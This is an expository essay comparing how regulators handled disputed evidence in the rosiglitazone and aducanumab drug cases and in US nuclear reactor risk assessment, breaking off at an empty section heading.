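In 2004 a court settlement in New York required GSK to post its trial results on a public website, as Medical Xpress (2010) reports. Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used these results for a meta-analysis, which combines trials to get a more precise estimate than any single one could give. They considered 116 trials and kept 42, according to *The Blow Up*, a later commentary. Each of the 42 had lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised comparison group and had recorded heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. They included 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on a placebo or another treatment.

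Nissen and Wolski combined them with the Peto method. For each trial, it takes the observed number of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group (O) and subtracts the number expected if the drug had no effect (E). If a trial with equal groups had three heart attacks, two of them on rosiglitazone, O would be 2 and E would be 1.5. The method adds up these differences and divides by the sum of their variances (V), which measure how much each difference could vary by chance:

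ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV.

*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reported an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74), which was not quite statistically significant. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks in the two groups.

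Critics first objected that there were few heart attacks, fewer than 200 among nearly 28,000 patients (about 0.6%). The lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 1, so a handful of cases moving from one group to the other could have removed the statistical significance.

The investigators had also designed the trials to measure blood sugar, and most trials had no committee to confirm reported heart attacks. In double-blind trials, mistaken diagnoses would affect both groups and would usually make a real difference look smaller. Unequal dropout is more worrying. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports that in 66% of the trials in a similar set that the FDA examined in 2010, a larger share of the comparison group than of the rosiglitazone group left early. If investigators stopped counting heart attacks when patients left, they would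 have missed more in the comparison group, making rosiglitazone look worse than it was.

The third objection was about trials in which nobody had a heart attack, which have no effect on the result because both O − E and V are zero. Supporters of the method can reply that such trials carry little information about a ratio, but thousands of patients without a heart attack are evidence that the absolute risk is small. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that in some reanalyses that corrected for these trials in other ways, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Friedrich and colleagues tried several methods in *Rosiglitazone*, and Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke replied that the increase in risk was similar with all of them.

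GSK's own analysis partly supported Nissen and Wolski's findings. In 2006 the company had pooled 42 trials with 14,237 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.31 (1.01 to 1.70) for ischaemic events. The FDA's analysis also agreed. But these analyses used largely the same trials, so their agreement mostly shows that the calculations were correct, and any bias in the underlying data would affect them all.

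### RECORD

RECORD was the long trial that European regulators had asked for in 2000. Its investigators followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. All the patients were already taking metformin or a sulphonylurea, the two standard types of diabetes pill. About half added rosiglitazone, and the others took both standard drugs.

The trial tested whether rosiglitazone was non-inferior, meaning not worse than the standard treatment by more than a set margin. Its main outcome was a first hospital stay or death from cardiovascular causes, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the hazard ratio had to be below 1.20. There were 321 such events with rosiglitazone and 323 without it, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16), so the drug met the non-inferiority criterion.

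| Outcome in RECORD | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 | 0.59–1.18 |
| Heart failure | 2.10 | 1.35–3.27 |

The doubling of heart failure confirmed a risk that regulators had known about since approval. The heart attack result is consistent with both no increase in risk and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. The width of its confidence interval implies that there were about 120 heart attacks, less than half of the 277 needed.

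RECORD was also open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. A committee that did not know judged the possible heart attacks, but it saw only the cases that doctors sent to it, and a doctor who trusted the drug might not have sent a doubtful one. The main outcome also included hospital stays, which partly depend on doctors' choices, and this could have hidden a difference in heart attacks. *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that patients on rosiglitazone also took more statins, which prevent heart attacks.

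Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer in the FDA's heart drug division, said the agency would have found the plan for RECORD unacceptable if it had reviewed the trial in advance. The FDA had not asked for the trial and had no say in its design.

### How the FDA's staff and advisers split

After the 2007 meta-analysis, two parts of the FDA gave conflicting advice. The Office of New Drugs, which reviews applications, wanted stronger warnings and a new trial. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs after approval, wanted rosiglitazone off the market. It agreed that there was no definitive proof, but argued that the seriousness of heart attacks and the drug's wide use outweighed the uncertainty. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, kept the drug on sale. In November 2007 the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about ischaemic events.

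Pouwels and van Grootheest discuss a proposal to give a separate safety body the power to withdraw drugs. They suggest that rosiglitazone would have left the market in 2007 if the surveillance office had held that power. An office that approved a drug may be slow to admit a mistake, but one whose only job is to look for harm may give too little weight to what patients would lose if the drug were withdrawn.

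The FDA also consulted its advisory committees in July 2007 and July 2010.

| Year | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Does rosiglitazone increase the risk of ischaemic events? | 20 yes, 3 no |
| 2007 | Should it stay on the market? | 22 yes, 1 no |
| 2010 | Is there significant concern about ischaemic events, compared with diabetes drugs of other types? | 18 yes, 6 no |
| 2010 | Is there such concern compared with pioglitazone, the similar drug? | 21 yes, 3 no |
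| 2010 | Is there significant concern about deaths, compared with pioglitazone? | 7 of 33 yes |
| 2010 | What should the FDA do? | 12 withdraw, 10 restrict and warn, 7 only strengthen warnings, 3 change nothing |

In 2007 at least 19 of the 20 members who thought the drug increased the risk still wanted it on sale. In 2010 at least 9 of the 21 who were concerned that it was worse than pioglitazone did not vote to withdraw it. They may have judged the evidence too weak for such a drastic step, or thought that some patients still needed the drug.

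Withdrawal got more votes than any other single option in 2010, but 20 of the 32 who chose an option wanted to keep the drug available in some form. When the votes are ordered from mildest to strictest, the median vote is for restricting access, which is what the FDA eventually did.

### The decisions of September 2010

The EMA renewed rosiglitazone's authorisation in March 2010, but two studies published on June 28 led it to reopen the case. In one, Nissen and Wolski expanded their meta-analysis to 56 trials, including RECORD. The ratio for heart attack fell to 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63), and the ratio for cardiovascular death fell to 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36).

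In the other, David Graham and colleagues compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone in the records of 227,571 older Americans. Patients on rosiglitazone had more strokes, more heart failure and more deaths, but not significantly more heart attacks (1.06, with an interval of 0.96 to 1.18). The first study, by contrast, had linked the drug to heart attacks but not to more cardiovascular deaths. Graham's patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, and after the publicity of 2007 doctors may have chosen differently for sicker patients.

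The FDA then pooled the trials of each drug separately. The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.80 (1.03 to 3.25) across 52 trials of rosiglitazone and 0.91 (0.53 to 1.53) across 29 trials of pioglitazone. The two sets of trials differed in length and in what they compared the drug with, so these results are weaker evidence for preferring pioglitazone than they appear.

After the 2007 review, GSK had started TIDE, a trial comparing the two drugs directly, which was to enrol 16,000 people and finish in 2015 or 2016. By July 2010 it had enrolled 1,332. The campaign group Public Citizen called the trial unethical in its *Letter Urging FDA to Halt Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Trial*, and the FDA stopped recruitment that month and the whole trial in September. Investigators would have had to tell volunteers that one of the drugs might be worse for their hearts and that they would probably not get it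 outside the trial. Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010), in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*, explain that the FDA no longer expected the answer to benefit the public enough to justify this. That view was reasonable once few people could take rosiglitazone, but stopping the trial also meant that nobody would find out which drug was safer.

Under the FDA's restrictions, new patients could get rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they had medical reasons not to take pioglitazone. Existing patients could continue if they seemed to benefit and acknowledged the risk. Doctors had to document that each patient qualified. About 600,000 people were affected, according to Drug Topics' *FDA restricts access to Avandia, cites increased cardiovascular risks*. In her decision memorandum, Woodcock called the evidence of harm "not robust or consistent" but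 said no reliable evidence refuted it.

The European committee concluded that rosiglitazone's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Its earlier warnings had not worked well. Records from British general practices showed that about 8% of the drug's users had a heart condition that should have ruled it out, and another 9% had a form of ischaemic heart disease that carried only a warning. GSK offered to accept tighter prescribing rules and limit the drug to use with metformin, but the committee thought these measures impractical.

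### What the two regulators disagreed about

The agencies had almost the same data, and the EMA's report draws heavily on the FDA's analyses. Blind and colleagues, much like Woodcock, describe the evidence as conflicting but impossible to refute. Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that the evidence was no more certain in 2010 than in 2007. In their view, regulators had earlier been able to wait for the RECORD trial, but by 2010 they had no large trial left to wait for.

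The two agencies disagreed about whether anyone still needed the drug. The rule p < B/(B + H) makes this clearer if B is the benefit over the patient's next best treatment. For someone who can take pioglitazone, which lowers blood sugar about as well, B is close to zero, so even a small chance of harm is enough to reject rosiglitazone. B is larger for someone who has run out of other options, so a greater chance of harm is acceptable.

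Woodcock and her colleagues believed that some patients would do better on rosiglitazone and that doctors could identify them. Some could not tolerate pioglitazone, and others might want to avoid it because the FDA was investigating whether it caused bladder cancer. The European committee could not define such a group. It added that everyone with type 2 diabetes already has an increased risk of heart disease, so there was no safe group to limit the drug to.

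The two regulators' starting points also differed. An official told the Associated Press (2010) that Europe had already restricted the drug heavily and that the agencies worked under different legal frameworks. Limiting rosiglitazone to a last resort was therefore a big change in the United States but would have changed little in Europe. This partly explains why their decisions differed, but the FDA still judged that the drug did more good than harm for some patients, and the EMA did not.

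| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | Stronger evidence of harm to withdraw the drug; stronger evidence of safety to lift the restrictions | That some group of patients clearly benefits |
| Who must show it? | Either side, depending on the change it wants | The company |
| Who judges? | The head of the drug centre, after a public hearing | An expert committee in private; the European Commission then makes its opinion binding |
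| What happens during the dispute? | The drug stays on sale with warnings | The same |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | The FDA can lift the restrictions | The company must supply data that identify such a group |

The public could follow the American dispute much more closely than the European one. Before its 2010 hearing, the FDA published the 765-page report it had given to the committee. Cohen (2010), in *Rosiglitazone: what went wrong?*, contrasts this with the secrecy of the European proceedings.

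### The second reading of RECORD

The FDA also ordered GSK to pay for an independent, patient-by-patient review of RECORD, partly to find heart attacks and deaths that doctors had never referred to the trial's committee. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out the review and confirmed the original results. In November 2013 the FDA lifted its restrictions on who could take the drug.

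Nissen criticised this decision. The review had answered the suspicion that investigators had missed or misclassified events in a way that favoured rosiglitazone. But RECORD was still too small to rule out a moderate increase in heart attacks, and the difference in statin use remained. The FDA had restricted the drug in 2010 because nothing refuted the risk, but in 2013 it accepted a review of the same trial as sufficient reassurance.

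In Europe, the suspension was still in place when the drug's authorisation expired, after GSK chose not to renew it. The EMA had required the company to identify a group of patients who would benefit before it would lift the suspension. A company has little reason to pay for a study to find such a group if doctors have already stopped prescribing the drug.

### Limits for the next diabetes drug

In 2008 the FDA issued guidance to prevent the same uncertainty with new diabetes drugs. It asked sponsors to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events (such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths) between patients taking the new drug and a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. A sponsor that met this limit could sell the drug while it ran further trials to show that the upper end was below 1.3. The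 FDA also recommended trials of at least two years.

If a drug has no effect on the heart, a sponsor that wants a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8 needs about 122 events, from 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 1.8)². The same formula gives about 610 events for the limit of 1.3. The guidance therefore let a sponsor start selling a drug after collecting about a fifth of the events, and collect the rest from trials that ran while the drug was on sale.

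Rosiglitazone would probably have failed the limit of 1.8 in 1999, since the interval for ischaemic events in its early trials went up to 3.6. The results available in 2010 are harder to judge because they conflict. The FDA's pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.44 (0.95 to 2.20) for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death combined, which fails the limit of 1.8. RECORD gave 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15) for the same outcomes, which passes even the stricter limit of 1.3. Sponsors can use a numerical limit to work out how much evidence to collect, but reviewers still have to decide which trials to believe.

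Large trials of two newer drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, later showed neither harm nor benefit to the heart. The Pink Sheet reported that some commentators then asked whether every diabetes drug needed the same test. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the two limits with a requirement for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in Phase 3 trials. The trials would have to include older patients and people with existing heart or kidney disease.

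## Aducanumab: approval against the outside advisers' vote

Regulators disagreed about rosiglitazone's harms after doctors had prescribed it for years. The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, came before approval and was about whether the drug helped patients. In November 2020 ten of eleven outside advisers told the FDA that the evidence of benefit was inadequate, and the eleventh was uncertain. Seven months later the agency approved the drug on the different ground that it removed a protein called amyloid from patients' brains.

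### Two identical trials, two results

Alzheimer's disease gradually destroys memory and then the ability to live independently. Patients' brains contain clumps of amyloid called plaques, and many researchers believe amyloid starts the disease. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid and helps the body clear it.

In 2015 Biogen began two Phase 3 trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. They enrolled 1,643 and 1,653 people with early Alzheimer's, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Each person received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks for about 18 months.

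*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* describes the main outcome, a score called the CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means greater impairment.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of about half the participants predicted that the trials would fail. The analysis pooled the two trials and assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both. FDA neurologists later argued that this assumption was wrong and that ENGAGE's poor results had therefore lowered the forecast for EMERGE. Investigators had also collected three more months of data before the trials stopped. In October 2019 Biogen announced that, with these data included, the high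 dose had met its goal in EMERGE, though it had still failed in ENGAGE.

*Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives these results for the high dose compared with placebo.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in CDR-SB at 78 weeks | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Decline relative to placebo | 22% less | 2% more |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

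Even the EMERGE result was small. Patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, so the drug delayed decline by about four months over a year and a half. The smallest change a clinician can record for one patient is half a point in one area, which is more than the average benefit of 0.39 points. The FDA's neurologists answered that the scale's design makes any change on it meaningful to a patient.

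The main risk was swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors find on scans and call ARIA. Swelling appeared in about 35% of patients on the high dose and 3% on placebo. About a quarter of people with abnormal scans had symptoms such as headache or confusion, and a few cases were serious.

### Neurologists against statisticians

The FDA's summary memorandum of June 2021 sets out the positions of the three groups of FDA reviewers who studied the application. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, recommended standard approval. So did the clinical pharmacologists, who study how a drug's effects depend on its dose. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, recommended against approval. All agreed that ENGAGE had failed but disagreed about how much this counted against EMERGE.

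Krudys found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive because patients on the high dose also did better on other measures of memory, thinking and daily life. The results of an earlier, smaller trial had also suggested a benefit. He had two explanations for ENGAGE's result.

The first explanation was the dose. Biogen initially gave less of the drug to carriers of a gene variant that makes brain swelling more likely, then raised their dose partway through the trials. ENGAGE was further along by then, so fewer of its patients received the higher dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 22% of patients reached full dosing in ENGAGE and 29% in EMERGE. The second explanation was that, by chance, a few more patients with very fast-moving disease were assigned to ENGAGE's high-dose group.

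Massie replied that the only valid comparison was the planned one between whole groups, because random assignment makes those groups alike. Patients who managed to take many full doses may differ from those who did not, and might have done better even without the drug.

The statisticians also found evidence against both explanations, according to the minutes of an internal FDA meeting published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce. People without the gene variant generally benefited less than carriers, even though they had been on the full dose throughout. Among EMERGE patients enrolled after the dose change, the low dose did better than the high one. Leaving out three of the four fastest decliners in ENGAGE did not change the trial's result, although the neurologists found that other ways of excluding such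 patients did.

The two sides also disagreed about whether chance could explain the results. The pharmacologists ran simulations and concluded that an ineffective drug was very unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The statisticians objected that their colleagues had chosen which outcomes to count after seeing the data, which makes a chance result look less likely than it was.

Simple arithmetic gives each side some support. A useless drug has about a 5% chance of passing at least one of two trials (1 − 0.975²). Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a benefit of 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. A useless or slightly useful drug might produce this result. On the other hand, if the drug worked equally well in both trials, a gap this large between them would arise by chance only about one time in 20. Krudys therefore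 had some reason to look for a difference between the trials, though a determined search through two large datasets will nearly always find one.

### Working with the company

In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. In June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together. Congressional staff later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, House Committee on Oversight and Reform and Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2022). Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA did not keep a complete record.

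FDA policy encourages staff to advise sponsors, and they had good reason to do so here because the disease was common, no treatment slowed it, and the data were unusually hard to interpret. The joint group also began with five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work. But by October 2019, nine months before Biogen finished its application, the FDA had told the company that the evidence pointed towards standard approval.

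The statisticians took part in the early analyses, but Massie recalled that the neurologists then said they no longer needed his team and stopped inviting it to the group's meetings. This exclusion seems more damaging than the number of contacts, because the officials who had spent a year with Biogen developing an explanation for ENGAGE were also judging that explanation, without the colleagues most likely to find fault with it.

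The FDA and a drug's sponsor normally write separate briefing documents for the outside advisers, so that the advisers can compare them. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs. FDA staff drafted a paragraph that the agency then asked Biogen to move into the company's own section. The FDA's statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due, although the document did include their separate review.

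An internal FDA review in May 2021 concluded that the contacts with Biogen were appropriate, though unusually extensive. It criticised the joint document because the agency's own staff disagreed about the drug.

### The votes of November 2020

The FDA put four questions to its advisory committee on November 6, 2020.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed without regard to ENGAGE, does EMERGE provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
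| Does the earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Eight of the eleven members voted no on the first question, even though it favoured the drug by excluding the failed trial. They were much more open on the third question, about whether aducanumab affected the disease itself, and nobody voted no.

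The committee never voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. Dunn told members during the meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to a letter from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### Approval for removing amyloid

In March and April 2021 a council of senior FDA officials discussed the application. Most members thought Biogen had not met the standard for normal approval and recommended a third trial. One argued that a false approval would be worse than a false rejection, since millions of people might take a useless drug and risk brain swelling. Another suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss it.

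The FDA's leaders took up that suggestion within three weeks. At a meeting on April 26, the heads of the agency's drug, biologics and cancer centres supported accelerated approval, as Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports. Sylva Collins, who ran the Office of Biostatistics, said the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7.

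Under the accelerated route, Biogen had to show that aducanumab reduced amyloid and that this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It no longer had to show that the drug slowed patients' decline. Reviewers on both sides could accept that the drug reduced amyloid, because levels had fallen clearly in all three trials, and more at higher doses, so the dispute was now about whether that reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

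Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, explained the decision to the committee's chairman. The accelerated route allows some doubt about a drug's benefit, so he did not consider such doubt a reason to refuse approval. The law requires only that a benefit be reasonably likely, and the FDA had several reasons to think it was. In EMERGE and the earlier trial, patients whose doses removed more amyloid had declined more slowly as a group. Among similar antibodies, those that removed more plaque tended to help patients more, and the older ones that had failed had removed little. Some of this evidence was new. Eli Lilly had announced favourable results for donanemab, a similar antibody, only in January 2021.

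Waiting for a third trial would also have left many people with early Alzheimer's in 2021 too ill to benefit by the time it finished. Patients live on average four to eight years after a diagnosis of dementia, and lost abilities do not come back. Even with approval, Biogen would have to run another trial, and in the meantime patients could decide with their doctors whether to take the risk.

This is a serious argument. Its main difficulty is that amyloid also fell in ENGAGE, but the patients did no better than those on placebo. The statisticians added that even in EMERGE, the patients who lost the most amyloid were not noticeably the ones who declined least. The pharmacologists answered that comparing individuals can hide a real relationship across a population. But in guidance issued in 2018 and still in force, the FDA itself had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect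 on amyloid would predict a benefit.

### The advisers who resigned

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". According to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*, he objected that accelerated approval was not meant as a backup for sponsors whose trials fell short of the normal standard.

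The comparison with didanosine helps his case. The FDA relied on cell counts for didanosine because survival would have taken longer to measure. With aducanumab, investigators had already measured the outcome patients care about, in more than 3,000 people, and had obtained contradictory results. The amyloid data still added something, because they connected aducanumab to evidence from other drugs. But outside experts would have wanted to examine that connection, and the FDA did not ask them to.

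The other objection was about procedure. David Knopman, a Mayo Clinic neurologist who had sat out the November vote because he had worked on one of the trials, said he did not want to be part of a "sham process". He thought the approval had been settled in advance, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The congressional evidence gives this some support, since the FDA was leaning towards approval a year before the committee met. But after the vote the agency gave up on standard approval, which its neurologists had wanted, partly because of the advisers' doubts about EMERGE.

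The first label made matters worse by covering everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. FDA staff had proposed the broad wording. Biogen's staff worried that it would damage the company's credibility, but decided not to object. A month after approval, following heavy criticism, the FDA limited the recommendation to early-stage patients at Biogen's request.

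### Payers as a second gate

Approval allowed Biogen to sell aducanumab, but few patients could afford it themselves. The company set the price at $56,000 a year and expected Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover more than 85% of its target patients. One internal Biogen estimate put the cost to Medicare at $12 billion in a single year. Medicare raised its 2022 premiums partly to prepare for the expense, including for people who would never take the drug.

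Several large hospitals declined to give aducanumab, and private insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs would not cover it. Biogen halved the price, but took in only $3 million from the drug in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for patients in approved studies. Its legal test is whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary", so its officials could ask again whether the drug made patients better. They required a randomised trial for any amyloid antibody with accelerated approval, but if an antibody had standard approval they would accept a less demanding study, such as a registry that tracks how patients do.

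| | FDA, standard route | FDA, accelerated route | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | The drug slows patients' decline | It removes amyloid, which is reasonably likely to slow decline | It improves patients' health |
| Who must show it? | Biogen | Biogen | Biogen, or researchers running an approved study |
| Who judges? | FDA officials, after an advisory vote | FDA officials, with no vote on amyloid | Medicare officials, after public comment |
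| What happens during the dispute? | No sales | Sales while another trial runs | Payment only within studies |
| How can anyone reverse the decision? | A new trial can overturn a rejection | The FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company neglects it | New evidence, or standard approval, can widen coverage |

Changing the endpoint let the FDA reach a decision without settling the argument about whether the drug worked. The June 2021 approval gave hospitals and insurers that doubted the evidence no new reason to believe it, and Biogen could not make them pay for the drug. The company shut down most of its sales operation for the drug a month after Medicare's decision.

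Payers are an odd second gate, though. They can weigh a drug's price, which the FDA cannot, but if they refuse to cover the drug, it stays on sale to anyone who can afford it. They also tend to decide separately, so a patient's access may depend on the insurer. The gate exists only for products that someone other than the user pays for.

Aducanumab was never approved in Europe. In December 2021 the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it, because the trials had conflicting results and nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen asked the committee to re-examine the application, then withdrew it in April 2022.

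### Confirming the benefit

The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. By then patients could have been taking it for eight years without anyone knowing whether it worked, and sponsors often finish such trials late.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Sponsors must now report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the trial fails or the sponsor does not pursue it properly. These changes address delays, but they do not set a standard for how good a surrogate endpoint has to be, which was the issue in dispute with aducanumab.

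Biogen began its confirmatory trial, ENVISION, in 2022. In January 2024 it announced that it was dropping the drug and ending the trial, to put its money into other Alzheimer's treatments. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. The FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw its approval.

### What later antibodies show

Biogen's next amyloid antibody, lecanemab, developed with Eisai, gave the FDA's supporters their best evidence. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, it slowed decline on the CDR-SB by 0.45 points over 18 months (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and standard approval that July. Medicare then agreed to cover it for patients whose doctors joined a registry. Donanemab also slowed decline in a large trial, and the FDA approved it in 2024.

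Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had approved aducanumab as head of the FDA's drug centre, used lecanemab to defend the earlier decision. According to Pink Sheet's *Relitigating Aduhelm*, she argued that the work on aducanumab had greatly improved the agency's understanding of amyloid as a surrogate. The lecanemab result makes it more likely that EMERGE detected a real effect, since the two benefits are similar in size. It also weakens the claim that removing amyloid does nothing for patients.

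But amyloid removal has not become a dependable predictor of clinical benefit. Roche's antibody gantenerumab reduced amyloid but failed in two large trials in 2022, though it removed less plaque than the company had expected. Even after approving lecanemab, the FDA did not rush to call amyloid a validated surrogate, as Pink Sheet's *As Aducanumab's US FDA Review Progressed, Support Grew For Accelerated Approval* notes.

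People still disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. Reviewers in 2026, including Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, judged the effect of these antibodies to be absent or too small to be clinically significant. The average effect for the whole class depends heavily on whether it includes older antibodies that removed little amyloid. But lecanemab's own benefit, 0.45 points, is small, and that drug too can cause brain swelling. Britain's regulator approved lecanemab in August 2024, and on the same day the body that decides which drugs the National Health Service should pay for published a draft recommendation against funding it.

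None of this shows whether the FDA was right in June 2021. EMERGE was then the only large successful trial of an amyloid antibody, and the good result for lecanemab did not come until 2022. Success with one antibody also does not prove that another works, because they bind to different forms of amyloid and differ in how often they cause swelling. ENVISION might have shown whether aducanumab works, but Biogen ended the trial early.

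## Nuclear reactor licensing: numerical risk limits and disputed estimates

The FDA could approve aducanumab because a benefit was "reasonably likely", without having to state a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has tried to be more exact. Since 1986 it has had numerical goals for how much risk a nuclear plant may add for people living nearby.

The NRC cannot ask for a trial to measure the risk of a meltdown, and operating experience alone provides little evidence about rare accidents. By 1978 the largest American commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting a core. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 100 per reactor-year, or one meltdown a year in a country with 100 reactors. Engineers therefore had to calculate the risk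 by analysing the plant's parts.

### Multiplying small probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts to estimate how often the system will have an accident. It usually starts with an event tree, which maps the sequences of events that could follow one initial fault. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core cool, and each pump fails to start once in every 100 attempts.

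| First pump | Second pump | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.00098 | Core safe |
| Works | Fails | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0000099 | Core safe |
| Fails | Works | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0000099 | Core safe |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 | Core melts |

The core melts once in ten million reactor-years. Each pump's failure rate of 1 in 100 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. If the motor breaks in 0.4% of attempts, the power is off in 0.3% and a worker has left a valve shut in 0.3%, the pump fails in about 1% of attempts.

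Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. But they may share a power supply, or the same worker may have shut both valves. Suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often as if the failures were independent. Adding a third pump would cut the frequency to one in a billion reactor-years if failures were independent, but only to about one in a million if the shared cause stops all three pumps.

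When pumps fail independently, engineers also get warnings they can learn from, because for every meltdown in the table there are about 200 pipe breaks in which only one pump fails. They get no such warnings before a flood that stops both pumps.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how this happens in a real reactor. It damaged cables serving several supposedly independent safety systems, partly because the plant had broken the rules on keeping those cables apart. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes the worst moment, five and a half hours in, when operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves and their only source of fresh cooling water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time.

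### A meltdown as likely as a deadly meteorite

The first full assessment of this kind began as an attempt to answer a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that the probability of such an accident was about one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, that figure came from a poll of experts, and the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

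In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a proper calculation. It took three years and cost about $4 million. By the time the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, came out, the new NRC had taken over regulation. The study's executive summary gave these estimates:

- A core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year.
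- An accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, which was also the estimate for a meteorite.
- Someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident there, compared with a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident.

The summary said it made no judgement on whether the risk was acceptable and that a broader segment of society should decide. But a reader who is told that reactors are about as dangerous as meteorites will probably not ask for more regulation.

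The comparisons also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The same summary estimated that a one-in-a-million accident would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or thousands in total. Even a complete count would not reflect that people choose to drive, while a plant's neighbours may have had no say.

### What the Lewis group found

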